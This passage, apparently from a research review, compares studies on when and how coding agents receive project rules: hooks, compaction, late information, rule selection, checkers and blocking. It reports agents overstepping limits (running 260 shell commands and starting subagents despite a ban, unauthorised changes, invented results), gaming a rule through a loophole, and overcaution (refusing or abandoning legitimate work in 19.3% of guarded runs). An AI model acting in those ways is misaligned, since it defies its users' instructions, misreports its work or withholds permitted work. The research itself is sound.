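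The experiment can show that delivery works, but not that it improves the result, because all 12 graded runs passed the tests, including the voluntary run and three with no memory tools. The hook runs took 95 and 102 turns, compared with 114 for the voluntary run. This difference could easily be chance, since most conditions had only one to three runs and runs of the same kind varied widely. Saha, who also built the tool, estimates that a reliable percentage would need 15 to 20 runs per condition.

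The voluntary search result would be weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the finding that agents opened 12 policy files in 347 runs. In both cases, the agent could finish its task without looking anything up. Failing to search a store differs from the failures in TriggerBench, where the relevant remark was already in the assistants' context.

### Ten facts and 138 compactions

Saha also tested what survives repeated compaction. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, audited 64 source files in one long session that the harness compacted repeatedly. At the start, the model read ten invented facts, such as a rollback deadline and a build freeze code, from a file that was then deleted. At the end, it had to include them in its report.

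In the session without stored notes, the first summary dropped all ten facts, and 106 of 108 summaries contained none. In the other session, a hook restored the facts after each of 138 compactions. That session's final summary also contained none of the facts, but the report contained all ten.

The session without notes also ended with ten correct facts, which the agent found by searching the harness's saved session files with shell commands. The two sessions therefore had the same final score, but they differed in what the agent had in context while it worked. That difference matters when the agent needs a fact before anyone asks for it. There was only one session of each kind.

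The hook delivered the facts when the session resumed after compaction, whether or not the next action needed them. The experiment therefore tests restoring information after compaction, not showing it at the moment of action. Like the list of saved instructions in the earlier compaction study, it supports keeping rules outside the summary and restoring them afterward.

Both sessions did contain a real rule, and the agent broke it each time. The prompt for each phase of the audit told the agent to read files only with the Read tool and never to use the shell or start subagents. In the session without notes, the agent ran 260 shell commands, the first after 15 compactions. In the session with notes, it also used the shell, and it started three subagents.

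Each session had 18 phases, and the harness compacted the context six to eight times per phase on average. The ban may often have dropped out of the summary long before the next prompt restated it. If the ban had been in the store with the ten facts, the probe would have tested a rule. The probe shows that a hook can keep text available through 138 compactions, but not whether the agent would have obeyed a rule delivered the same way.

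Restoring the facts took about 240 tokens each time, or 34,000 over the session. The session with notes cost 36% more in total, but much of that may have other causes. The agent in that session could read less at once, and it lost track of the audit's plan. The notes reliably restored ten facts, but nobody had stored the plan, so it was left to the summaries. At one point the agent was working on an invented "Phase 52" of an audit with 16 phases.

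### Information that arrives partway through

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) varied timing more directly than the other studies. The agent started 84 tasks without some essential information, then received it partway through in a user message that might begin "By the way, I should have mentioned". In two comparison conditions, the agent either had all the information from the start or never got the missing part.

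They timed the message by each task's expected length. If an agent needed an average of 20 actions with full information, the message for the 50% condition arrived at action 10. The table covers two of the three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real code. The figures are the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

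| Missing information | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: the goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas: where the data is | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: the goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: a constraint | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

The constraint row is the closest to a project rule. A constraint that arrived at 10% was as useful as one given at the start. One that arrived at 90% still helped, but its benefit fell from 25 points to 12. The sample is small, and moving the message from 10% to 90% changed the outcome in about four of 31 cases.

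Supplying a missing goal on MCP-Atlas lost its value much faster. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet but did not specify CSV, and the agents chose JSON. When the correction came halfway through, two of three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came 90% of the way through, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

The paper's results do not support, as a general rule, its abstract's claim that information arriving after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never getting it. On MCP-Atlas, messages about the location of data did worse than no message when they arrived at the 90% point (25% against 33%). But late constraints never fell below the baseline on any benchmark, according to the paper's results section.

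### When a late rule causes rework

Gulati and colleagues describe one case in which a late constraint did harm. Agents had to write a budget report and weren't told at the start that all figures must be in thousands. Without that constraint, they produced a correct report in ordinary units. When it arrived halfway through, agents tried to convert the existing figures and sometimes introduced rounding errors or inconsistent formatting. Their partial scores then fell below those of agents that never received the constraint.

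This example illustrates how harm can happen but is not a measured effect. The task came from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace where no constraint task succeeded in any condition, even when the agent had full information from the start. The paper gives no figures for the partial scores.

To explain the loss from delay, the paper uses a simple model. Let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. Then:

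```
value of information at time t  ≤  value at the start × (1 − C(t))
```

Suppose having the migration rule at the start raises the chance of compliance by 40 percentage points. If a quarter of the agent's actions already depend on changing migration 0042 when the rule arrives, the rule can add at most 30 points. The study did not measure C(t), so this formula is a possible explanation of the results, but they do not confirm it.

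The formula also assumes that the agent cannot undo its earlier actions. That is true if the agent has already run the edited migration on a live database. In a code repository, the agent can usually restore the file, so a late rule may keep its full value but require extra work. But the formula also leaves out errors made while repairing old work, which caused the harm in the budget case.

The amount of rework depends on how much the agent has built on its wrong assumption. A rule that all amounts of money are in cents can affect every file from the first step, so a hook that shows it only when the agent reaches the payments folder would be too late. But a rule about which command runs the tests can be delayed without causing rework, as long as the agent sees it just before running them.

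The study also estimated wasted work by counting the actions an agent took that a fully informed agent did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average rose from 0.7 actions when the message came at 10% to 10.4 when it came at 90%. This overstates the waste, because some extra actions may have taught the agent something useful about the code.

These results favour early delivery, but they do not refute the argument for showing a rule at the moment of action. The researchers delivered the message at fixed fractions of the task, regardless of when the agent took the action it governed. The tasks were also fairly short, with 6 to 20 actions on MCP-Atlas and up to 121 on SWE-Bench Pro. In a 20-action task, little context builds up after a constraint given at the start. The experiment therefore measures the harm of late delivery but is a weak test of whether recency helps.

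Letting agents choose when to ask for information did not solve the problem. In 300 further sessions, agents could ask the user questions, and their prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Always present or available on demand

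If agents rarely look things up, a project might do better to give them its whole guide. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared three arrangements: no guide, the full AGENTS.md in every request, and a set of topic files that the agent could choose to read, with a hint telling it to consult them. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted up to 17 tasks from three Python projects, three times each.

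| Agent | No guide | Always present | On demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, tasks solved | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, tasks solved | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

Across 288 runs, the choice made no detectable difference to correctness. Khatri estimates that any effect is smaller than 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. These limits are tentative because an experiment of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks.

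Khatri examined the near misses and found that the agents had failed for lack of skill, for instance by choosing the wrong design or making a subtle error in a correct plan. No line in AGENTS.md would have fixed these failures, and moving a rule to a better place cannot change the outcome of a task that doesn't depend on that rule.

The effect on resource use was small and uneven. Codex averaged 32 tool calls in all three conditions, and its running time hardly changed. Claude Code stored fewer new tokens in its prompt cache with the on-demand files than with no guide. Khatri attributes this to the short hint taking up less room than the full file, but that would only explain a reduction compared with the always-present guide.

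One result comes closer to measuring whether the agent followed the guide. The AGENTS.md for opshin, one of the three projects, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the guide, 2.44 times with the guide always present, and 1.67 times with the file on demand. Average running times were 2,689, 2,066 and 2,032 seconds, respectively.

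Opshin was also the only project where the on-demand file had the same content as AGENTS.md. In the other two, the topic files contained roughly 10 and 18 times as many words. The opshin result is therefore the study's best comparison of the same text delivered in two ways. But it involves very few tasks, and one of them accounts for much of the total. Khatri found the pattern after the main analysis and calls it exploratory. The agent may have followed the warning more often because it had read the warning more recently, but the study did not test that.

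### An override that failed until someone moved it

A rule shown late sometimes has to replace an earlier one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a small case involving an agent that reviews documents. Its prompt had an emphatic instruction to read a reference file first. When the agent ran without file tools, it kept trying to follow that instruction, and four test cases timed out.

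An automatic prompt editor added a plain sentence below the instruction, telling the agent not to call file tools when they were unavailable. This fixed two of the four cases. The editor then rewrote the sentence as a "superseding priority override" and moved it above the original instruction, after which all four cases passed.

Wahi concludes that position determines which instruction the agent follows. But the rewrite changed the wording as well as the position, because it also told the agent not to retry and to disregard any earlier instruction to retrieve files. Tsuchida and colleagues found that wording alone can make a large difference. The evidence is also two extra passes in single runs, and Wahi says that rerunning an unchanged set of tests can change the result by one case.

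Wahi's explanation is that the agent read the first instruction, began the tool call and never reached the override. This cannot be literally true, because the model receives the whole prompt before it writes anything. The agent may have given more weight to the emphatic instruction. McMillan found no detectable effect when a second file contradicted the target rule, so a conflict doesn't always have this result.

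Both versions of the override were in the prompt from the start, so the case provides no evidence about timing. It does suggest that an exception delivered through a hook should name the instruction it replaces, and that the developer should, if possible, edit that instruction so the agent doesn't have to choose between the two.

### Changing the message's role or repeating it

Bui reports, without giving figures, that OpenDev's agent complied with reminders noticeably more when they were sent as user messages than as system messages. Part of any gain from moving a rule out of the system prompt may therefore come from the change in message role.

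The role can affect the quality of the work too. *SCOPE* (2025) compared placing guidelines in the system prompt and in the user prompt. With the user prompt, agents made fewer errors (1,000 versus 1,461) but were less accurate. The paper suggests that agents treated guidelines in the user prompt as explicit orders and became too cautious. A study of hooks should therefore measure both whether agents follow the rule and whether they finish their tasks.

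A reminder also changes how often the agent reads a rule. *From Plan to Action* (2026) gave coding agents a plan for fixing a bug and, in one condition, repeated it periodically. The repetition improved DeepSeek-V3's compliance with the plan but made little difference for the other models. The reminders came at intervals rather than when the agent reached each step, so this result is evidence only about repetition.

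### Timing, awareness or neither

A study can contain both a clean comparison and a confounded one, so the table classifies comparisons rather than papers. *Awareness* here means having the information in context at all.

| Comparison | What changes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: no help or quoted clause | Whether AGENTS.md contains the rule | Awareness |
| Yang and colleagues: quoted clause or feedback | Timing, notice of a violation and a second attempt | Neither |
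| Saha: voluntary lookup or hooks | Whether the notes reach the agent, and when | Mainly awareness |
| Saha: compaction with or without stored facts | Whether the facts return after compaction, plus the reading limit | Mainly awareness |
| Gulati and colleagues: message at 10% or 90% | When the same message arrives | Timing, but not the moment of action |
| Khatri: no guide or guide always present | Whether the agent has the guide | Awareness, measured by task success |
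| Khatri: always present or on demand | Who retrieves the text and, in two projects, its content | Neither |
| Wahi: first or second override | Wording and position | Neither |

Only Gulati and colleagues varied when the same message was shown, and showing it earlier was usually better. Awareness has clearer benefits for some rules, such as disclosure, but a developer can provide it without a hook by adding the clause to AGENTS.md.

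Adding one condition to Yang and colleagues' benchmark could supply the missing comparison. A hook would show the verification clause when the agent first tries to write its pull-request description, with the same wording as in AGENTS.md and no mention of a violation. The hook would have to block that first attempt and allow the next, so that the agent reads the clause before writing the final description. Agents with the clause in AGENTS.md would also need their first attempt blocked, but without the hook showing the clause, so that both groups are interrupted equally. Any difference in how often the two groups ran the checks would then come from when they read the rule.

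## Comparisons of systems that select, show and check rules

A harness that shows rules at the moment of action usually also chooses which rules to show, checks the agent's work and refuses some tool calls. Several systems published in 2026 combine these measures, with large reported gains in compliance. Some of the papers include *ablations*, in which the researchers remove one part of a system and run the tests again. In the most detailed ablation, choosing the relevant rules made a small difference and checking the agent's work made a larger one. None of the ablations changes only when the rules are shown.

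### From a correction to a rule

Users who correct a coding agent often have to repeat the correction in the next session. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer around Codex or Claude Code that turns corrections into stored rules. A language model checks each user message for a lasting requirement. "Refactor this file" is a task, a request to add no dependencies during one refactoring job is a temporary limit, and a request never to add dependencies in this project becomes a rule. If the model cannot determine what the user wants or how widely it applies, TellOnce stores no rule.

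TellOnce records each lasting requirement as a behaviour, its scope, the conditions for applying it and any exceptions. It then compares the new requirement with its existing rules, so a later correction can revise an old rule instead of contradicting it. Suppose a user finds that the agent has changed migration 0042 and tells it never to edit applied migrations in this project. The scope is the project, and the condition is that the migration has been applied. If the user later allows edits to migrations that have run only on a developer's own machine, TellOnce can add that exception to the same rule.

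TellOnce also tries to prepare a check for each rule. A simple rule without conditions, such as a word limit, gets a short program. A rule that needs interpretation gets written criteria for a second language model to apply. TellOnce uses the check only if it gives the expected verdict on three to nine test cases. If no check passes, the agent still sees the rule, provided its meaning is clear. In a separate test, eight of 12 checkable rules got a check that passed all its cases.

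In later tasks, the system can act at four points:

1. When the user sends a message, a model selects the rules that apply, and the harness adds their full text to the user's turn.
2. Before a tool call runs, the harness can refuse it.
3. After a tool call, the harness can report a violation, but it cannot undo the call.
4. Before the agent delivers its answer, the harness can ask for a revision and check the new version.

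In the main experiments, the harness requests at most three revisions per user message. The agent can appeal a verdict once per delivery. When the checker lacks the evidence for a verdict, it returns "unknown". If this happens around a tool call, the agent gets a non-blocking reminder.

The agent therefore receives the rules with the user's message, and only the checks respond to what it does afterwards. In the phone-number session, this has the same weaknesses as a hook on the user's prompt. The migration rule would arrive at step 1, and only if the selector classed it as relevant.

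The experiments used a version of TellOnce that can act around every tool call, but the released plugins do less. The Claude Code plugin supplies rules only when the user submits a prompt and checks the work only when the agent tries to stop, so a developer who installs it should not expect to match the published figures.

### Choosing which rules to show

Zhou and colleagues tested TellOnce with three models and three simulated users who each had their own preferences. The agent first received corrections while working through a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the stored rules and gave the agent new tasks without corrections. The two benchmarks were ClawArena, which contains questions about a folder of files that changes over time, and the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. The agents ran in Codex and Claude Code, but most of the tasks weren't programming.

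The ablation compares four conditions that share the same stored rules. In the first, the agent gets all the rules as text, and in the second, only the selected ones. The third is the full system's answer just before the final repair, and the fourth is the answer it delivers. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences, and how many percentage points each part of the system removed.

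| Benchmark and model | All rules as text | Selection | Earlier checks | Final repair | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.6 | −4.8 | −13.0 | −2.1 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.7 | −3.2 | −11.4 | −4.9 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.3 | −1.6 | −10.7 | −5.2 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.8 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 12.6 |
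| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.5 | 14.5 |

Selection lowered violations in all six comparisons, by 1.0 to 4.8 points. Only the number of rules changed between the first two conditions, so comparing them isolates the effect of selection. The reductions are small compared with the variation between users. With Luna on ClawArena, for example, the three users' violation rates had a standard deviation of 19 points when the agent saw every rule.

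In a smaller test of six models on 19 coding tasks, Zhou and colleagues found no benefit from showing only the relevant rules. They took the tasks and 29 preference checks from one user's past corrections. The agents satisfied 31.6% of the checks without rules, 55.0% with all 29 rules and 54.0% with only the relevant ones. This agrees with McMillan's result that a longer instruction file did not detectably reduce compliance.

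A project with hundreds of rules might gain more from selection, but selection becomes less reliable as the number of rules grows. TellOnce's selector found 93.3% of the applicable rules when 47 were stored, but only 80.0% when 497 were stored. An agent that gets only the selected rules never sees the other 20%, whereas a long instruction file at least contains them.

Selection is also a feature of a system by Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, which has a useful format for conditional rules. Each rule has five fields, and the migration rule would look like this:

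- **When:** the task requires a change to an existing table.
- **Do not:** edit a migration that has been applied.
- **Unless:** the user has asked for that migration to be corrected.
- **Instead:** add a new migration.
- **Apply at:** changes to project files.

The "instead" field gives the agent a way to finish its task, unlike the bans on AI contributions that Yang and colleagues studied. Dai and Wang derived 15 such rules from 461 records of past failures and sorted them into five groups by type of work. A skill instructs the agent to identify the type of work and load the matching rules before it uses a tool, but the system does not block any calls.

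The AgentGuard evaluation ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 tasks, three times with the rules and three times without. Each task contained one step designed to provoke a mistake. Runs with abnormal behaviour, such as unauthorised changes or invented results, fell from 69.0% without the rules to 26.7% with them, and fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The agent without AgentGuard had no rules at all, so these figures show the effect of having rules but not whether loading them by type of work helped.

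Even well-chosen rules can make an agent too cautious. Reviewers recorded the agent refusing or abandoning legitimate work in 19.3% of the guarded runs and in none of the baseline runs. They could see from the records which runs had the rules, and this may have influenced their verdicts.

### Finding the moment before a mistake

TellOnce selects its rules once per user message. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a system that also looks for rules between tool calls, which brings it closer to point-of-action delivery. A language model turns users' corrections and the agent's own failed calls into rules written as short commands. For each rule, the model then reviews the session where the mistake happened and identifies when the agent would have needed the rule to avoid it. For a rule about a tool, this is the step before the faulty call, and that step becomes the trigger.

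Suppose the agent read migration 0031 in an earlier session, edited it and received a correction. The trigger would be the moment between the read and the edit. The system stores a numerical representation of the session up to that moment. In a new session, it computes the same kind of representation from the request and all the tool calls and results so far. If the two are similar enough, it shows the rule.

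This method doesn't require anyone to write path patterns, and it automatically favours cues that appear before the model has composed the action. The drawback is that the match depends on much more than the file. If the earlier session was about invoices and the new one is about phone numbers, the two may look different even though both eventually reach db/migrations.

The system delivers its rules in two stages:

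1. Before the agent starts, it adds formatting rules and any rule whose trigger matches the request. They appear at the start of the conversation as an invented exchange between the user and the assistant.
2. Between tool calls, it searches again and adds newly triggered rules to the system prompt for the next request.

In the second stage, the model receives the rule before it writes its next action, whereas text from a PreToolUse hook arrives after the model has written the action. However, the rule goes into the system prompt, ahead of the whole conversation, so it isn't the most recent text in the context. The paper's token counts also don't account for losing the prompt cache.

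Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested five successive versions on 71 scenarios from financial analysis and customer support. In each scenario, the system learned from work on one company and the agent then worked on another. With Claude Opus 4.7, average compliance was 10% without memory and 55%, 63%, 70%, 82% and 95% with the five versions.

The last step, from 82% to 95%, introduced the triggers and the two-stage delivery. It also turned users' corrections into commands, merged duplicates and resolved conflicts between users. The researchers did not test the final system with its second stage switched off, and they acknowledge that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of triggering or placement.

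The second stage should help most with rules that depend on what the agent finds along the way, but the results for single scenarios give only a hint of this. For the 12 scenarios about conditional rules, average compliance rose from 84% to 95% between the last two versions. Ten were already at 100%, so the whole gain comes from the other two. One rose from 0% to 100%, and the other from 10% to 40%. The third version had scored 60% on the first of these without the new triggers.

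Another test resembles giving the agent a rule both early and late. For 54 of the scenarios, the researchers kept the original conversation, including the user's corrections, in the context. Compliance was 69% with the conversation alone and 90% when Decision Context added its rules. But some of those rules came from failed tool calls, and no user had stated them. In the ten scenarios that needed such rules, compliance was 0% with the conversation alone and more than 80% with the full system. If all ten were among the 54, they would account for about 15 points of the 21-point gain.

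The final system also did no better, and sometimes slightly worse, when each rule came with a one-sentence reason. Tsuchida and colleagues found that adding a reason had mixed effects. A study of timing should therefore use the same explanations, if any, in every arm.

### Checking the agent's work

In the TellOnce ablation, checking mattered more than selection on ClawArena. Checks during the work lowered the violation rate by 10.7 to 13.0 points, and the final repair lowered it by another 2.1 to 5.2. On MemoryArena, the two together lowered it by only 0.7 to 2.7 points. Giving the agent the selected rules had already brought the rate there down to between 14% and 17%, so the checks had less to correct.

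The earlier checks combine refusals before tool calls with feedback after them, and the ablation does not separate their effects. Its selected-rules and before-repair figures also come from different runs, so some of the gap between them may be chance.

The same model, GPT-6 Luna, checked the agent's work during the session and scored the final result. The scorer was not told which system had produced an answer, and it judged against the user's actual preferences instead of the learned rules. Even so, if the model makes the same error about a preference in both roles, the agent can revise its work to fit that error and get credit for it. Agents that only received text could not do this, so the reported benefit of checking may be too high.

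The smaller test on 19 coding tasks is consistent with the ablation. Compliance rose from 54.0% with the relevant rules to 70.1% when the rules also had explicit criteria and a checker used them. Because the form of the rules also changed, checking may not explain the whole 16-point increase.

*ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the agent prove that it has followed the rules. After the agent writes a plan, a second model attaches the relevant rules to the plan's steps and adds any work they require. The agent must then submit evidence for each strict rule before it can mark a step as complete, and for some rules it must also run a test. Afterwards, the user comments on how the agent applied the rules, and a model proposes better wording for them.

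The first phase helps with a weakness of late delivery. In the phone-number session, the plan might contain a step to lengthen the phone column, and ZORO would put the migration rule beside it at step 5. The agent could then plan a new migration from the start. ZORO asks for evidence only after the agent has written the code, so that request can only prompt a correction.

The researchers tested the first two phases on nine programming tasks in two web applications they built. The agent, Cline with Claude Sonnet 4.6, did each task once in each of four arms. In every arm, AGENTS.md contained all the rules. The table shows the percentage of rules the agent followed. *Process rules* concern what the agent does while working, such as asking before a destructive action. *Coding rules* concern the code itself, such as naming conventions.

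| Arm | All rules | Process rules | Coding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md only | 51 | 35 | 59 |
| The agent also marks steps as complete | 55 | 49 | 59 |
| The plan also contains the rules | 68 | 72 | 66 |
| The agent also has to prove compliance | 80 | 87 | 75 |

Adding the rules to the plan raised compliance by 13 points, but not statistically significantly. The demand for proof added 12 points, which was significant. Both estimates are uncertain because each arm ran the nine tasks only once. The two engineers who scored the sessions also read the chat histories, so they would have seen when an agent was submitting proof.

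In the plan condition, a model has selected the rules, the agent sees them a second time, and they appear next to the work they concern. Any of these changes could explain the gain. Coding rules probably improved less because an agent can often infer a naming convention from the existing code, but it can't infer from the code that it should ask before deleting data.

The full system used about four times as many tokens as the baseline. Its proof that the agent followed a rule is also only as good as the rule itself. In one session, a rule required the interface to show changes without a hard refresh. The agent wrote code that reloaded the page automatically, which satisfied the rule's wording because the user no longer had to refresh, but defeated its purpose. Showing the rule at a better time would not have helped, because the agent already had the rule and used a loophole in it.

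Revising the rules may help with such cases. In a study, 12 experienced programmers each completed two tasks using Codex and ZORO. The agent correctly applied 60 of 77 enforced rules (77.9%) in the first task and 84 of 89 (94.4%) in the second. Participants revised 13 rules between the tasks, and the agent then applied 12 of them correctly. The study had no comparison group, and participants chose different tasks and rules the second time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the revisions. All 12 said they would use such a system in their everyday work, although five reported more mental effort.

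ZORO did not show the same benefit on the TellOnce benchmarks. In Zhou and colleagues' main comparison, its violation rate on ClawArena was between 99% and 100%, about the same as with no memory. This may be a poor test of ZORO, which Ma and colleagues designed for long programming plans and for a user who chooses the rules to enforce. Still, the result suggests that ZORO's gains depend on the kind of work.

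### A refusal also delivers a rule

A refusal that states the rule stops the call, puts the rule's text just before the agent's next attempt, tells the agent that it has broken the rule and gives it another try. If a study compares a rule in the prompt with the same rule enforced by blocking, it measures these four effects together.

Separating the effect of the refusal from the effect of its text would require an arm in which the harness refuses the call without giving a reason. If agents in that arm complied after a refusal as often as agents given a reason, the text would be adding nothing. None of the studies here includes such an arm, but one compares two forms of blocking.

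Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, express rules as logical formulas about the order and content of tool calls. Before each call, a program adds it to the record of earlier calls and tests whether the result breaks a formula. No language model is involved, so the same record always gets the same verdict. For example, the following formula says that every search must eventually be followed by a citation:

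```
G(search → F cite)
```

*G* means "at every point" and *F* means "at some later point". The harness cannot enforce this formula during the session, because the agent might still provide the citation. The same problem would arise with a rule that the agent must document every schema change. The program can refuse an edit to an applied migration as soon as the agent proposes it, but it can detect missing documentation only after the session ends.

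The experiment used artificial tools with names such as tool_a, which performed simple arithmetic. The agents had to follow procedures of 2 to 50 calls. Each of seven models did 360 runs in each of three settings:

- **Unaided:** the agent works without interference, and the program scores the finished run.
- **Block-and-warn:** the harness refuses a call that breaks a rule and returns a warning, but it lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged.
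- **Soft-block:** the harness also refuses such calls, but it ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

The table gives the average compliance score, which is the weighted percentage of requirements that a run satisfied.

| Model | Unaided | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 61.7 | 71.7 | 62.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9 | 96.1 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 87.4 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
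| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6 | 86.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 90.9 | 89.6 | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5 | 82.3 | 73.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1 | 89.1 | 72.4 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models and raised the average across models from 76.4% to 85.5%. The two models that got worse had the highest or second-highest unaided scores. With soft-block, the average was 74.7%, slightly below the unaided average. Soft-block was the worst setting for three models according to Elkoussy and Perez's figures, although they write that it was the worst for four. They attribute its poor results to runs that ended without giving the agent a chance to recover.

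Block-and-warn lets a repeated call through, so the agents could have overridden the refusals, but they rarely did. This suggests that a refusal can work by making an agent reconsider. It doesn't show whether the content of the warning mattered, since an agent might also change its approach after an unexplained refusal. The procedures were arbitrary, so the agents had no existing habits to overcome. An agent in real use that thinks editing migration 0042 is the sensible fix may be more likely to repeat the call.

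Refusing an action can also do damage when an agent is halfway through a multi-step change, because stopping there may leave the system in an inconsistent state. For example, a harness might let the agent change the validation code to accept longer phone numbers, then refuse the database edit and end the run. Customers could then enter numbers that the database cannot store.

### What differs between the arms

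The table separates the measures in each comparison. *Selection* means changing which rules the agent gets before it acts. *Timing* means changing when the agent gets rule text or feedback during the work. *Repetition* means that the agent may see a rule again.

| Comparison | Selection | Timing | Repetition | Checking | Blocking | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: all rules or selected rules | Yes | No | No | No | No | None |
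| Zhou and colleagues: selected rules or full system | Slightly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Further attempts |
| Vahdat and Vaezipoor: fourth or fifth version | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Wording, handling of conflicts |
| Ma and colleagues: plan without or with rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | More detailed plan |
| Ma and colleagues: without or with proof | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Steps only | Further attempts |
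| Dai and Wang: without or with AgentGuard | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Baseline has no rules |
| Elkoussy and Perez: unaided or block-and-warn | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | First attempt only | Further attempts |

Only the first comparison changes a single measure. All the others change timing together with something else that could explain the result. Subtracting one ablation's result from another's would not isolate the effect of timing either, because the 13-point gain from Decision Context's final version and the selection effect of up to 4.8 points in TellOnce come from different tasks, models and scoring methods.

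### An experiment that isolates timing

A direct test would use the same model, harness version and tasks in three arms. Every agent would have the same instruction file, with perhaps 40 ordinary project rules. One further rule, the target, would be delivered differently in each arm:

| Arm | At the start of the session | When the agent first reads a matching file |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Shown | Not shown |
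| Point of action | Not shown | Shown |
| Both | Shown | Shown |

The wording would be identical everywhere. Hooks could supply both copies, one when the session starts and one after the read, to keep the message's role the same too. The researchers would still need to inspect the requests to the model, because the harness may wrap the two copies differently.

Comparing the first two arms isolates the effect of timing, because each agent gets the rule at most once and from the same kind of source. Comparing the second and third shows whether an early copy helps, for example by improving the plan. Comparing the first and third shows what a developer gains by adding a hook and leaving the instruction file as it is. That gain could come from repetition as well as timing. A fourth arm, in which the second copy appears at a fixed step unrelated to the migration, would help separate the two.

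A script would score each session after it ended, and the agent would never see the score. Nothing in the experiment would block a call or comment on the agent's work. The script should record both the first attempted edit and the final files. If scoring a rule needs human judgement, someone should first remove the rule and the hook's messages from the transcript so that the scorers cannot tell which arm they are reading.

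As in the simpler two-arm test, the denominator is every session whose task requires a change to an existing table. The hook's log would show how many of those sessions ended without the hook running. The tasks should also be long enough for a lot of text to build up before the rule applies. A pilot could check that agents with the static rule comply in about 70% of sessions, which leaves room for improvement.

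The number of sessions depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose point-of-action delivery raises compliance from 70% to 80%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. For independent runs, the standard formula gives the number needed in each arm:

```
n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20)]² / (0.80 − 0.70)²
  ≈ 293
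```

The value 0.75 is the average of the two compliance rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and chance of detection.

Repeated runs of one task are not independent, because some tasks are harder than others. If each task runs three times and the results of its runs correlate at 0.5, the required number grows by this factor:

```
1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2
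```

Each arm then needs about 586 runs, or roughly 195 tasks with three runs each. Three arms would take about 1,760 sessions.

This calculation assumes that each arm has a separate set of tasks. When all arms use the same tasks, a hard task lowers compliance in each of them, so part of the variation cancels out when the arms are compared. Dai and Wang ran the same 100 tasks three times in each arm, and their confidence intervals imply that this helps by a factor of about 1.7 for abnormal runs and 1.3 for fully successful ones, which would put the requirement between 390 and 490 runs per arm. But the factor is about 2.5 for over-refusal, so researchers should run a pilot to estimate it for their own outcome.

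Detecting a smaller effect takes far more runs, about 1,250 independent runs per arm for a rise from 70% to 75%, and TellOnce's selection effect was no larger than that. Testing more than one comparison also raises the number. If the researchers split the 5% significance level equally between two planned comparisons, detecting a ten-point rise takes about 355 independent runs per arm instead of 293.

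Adding new tasks usually provides more information than repeating the same ones. If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, three of them provide only as much information as one and a half independent runs. With 600 sessions per arm, researchers would learn more about the average effect from 600 different tasks than from 200 tasks run three times each, if they can find that many tasks to which the rule applies.

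## Evidence from real repositories and production agents

Until someone runs such an experiment, records of ordinary use can at least show which rules agents break and what happens when a company adds reminders to its customers' sessions. The best of these records is a study of public commits (saved sets of changes to a project), but it covers only static delivery. The evidence on reminders comes from companies and developers describing the agents they build.

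### Turning instructions into scripts

The 59.8% mean compliance rate mentioned earlier comes from *Do They Do as They Are Told?*. The researchers combined two public datasets, one of instruction files and one of commits by coding agents, and matched each commit with the version of the file in force at the time. This gave them 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits from 268 repositories whose developers used GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or Codex. They kept only commits with strong signs that an agent had written them, such as a bot account.

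A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions from the files, but the researchers could test only 2,053 of them.

| Requirement, applied in order | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| The model extracted it as a possible instruction | 14,902 |
| The file states it directly | 10,324 |
| It describes a concrete action | 8,726 |
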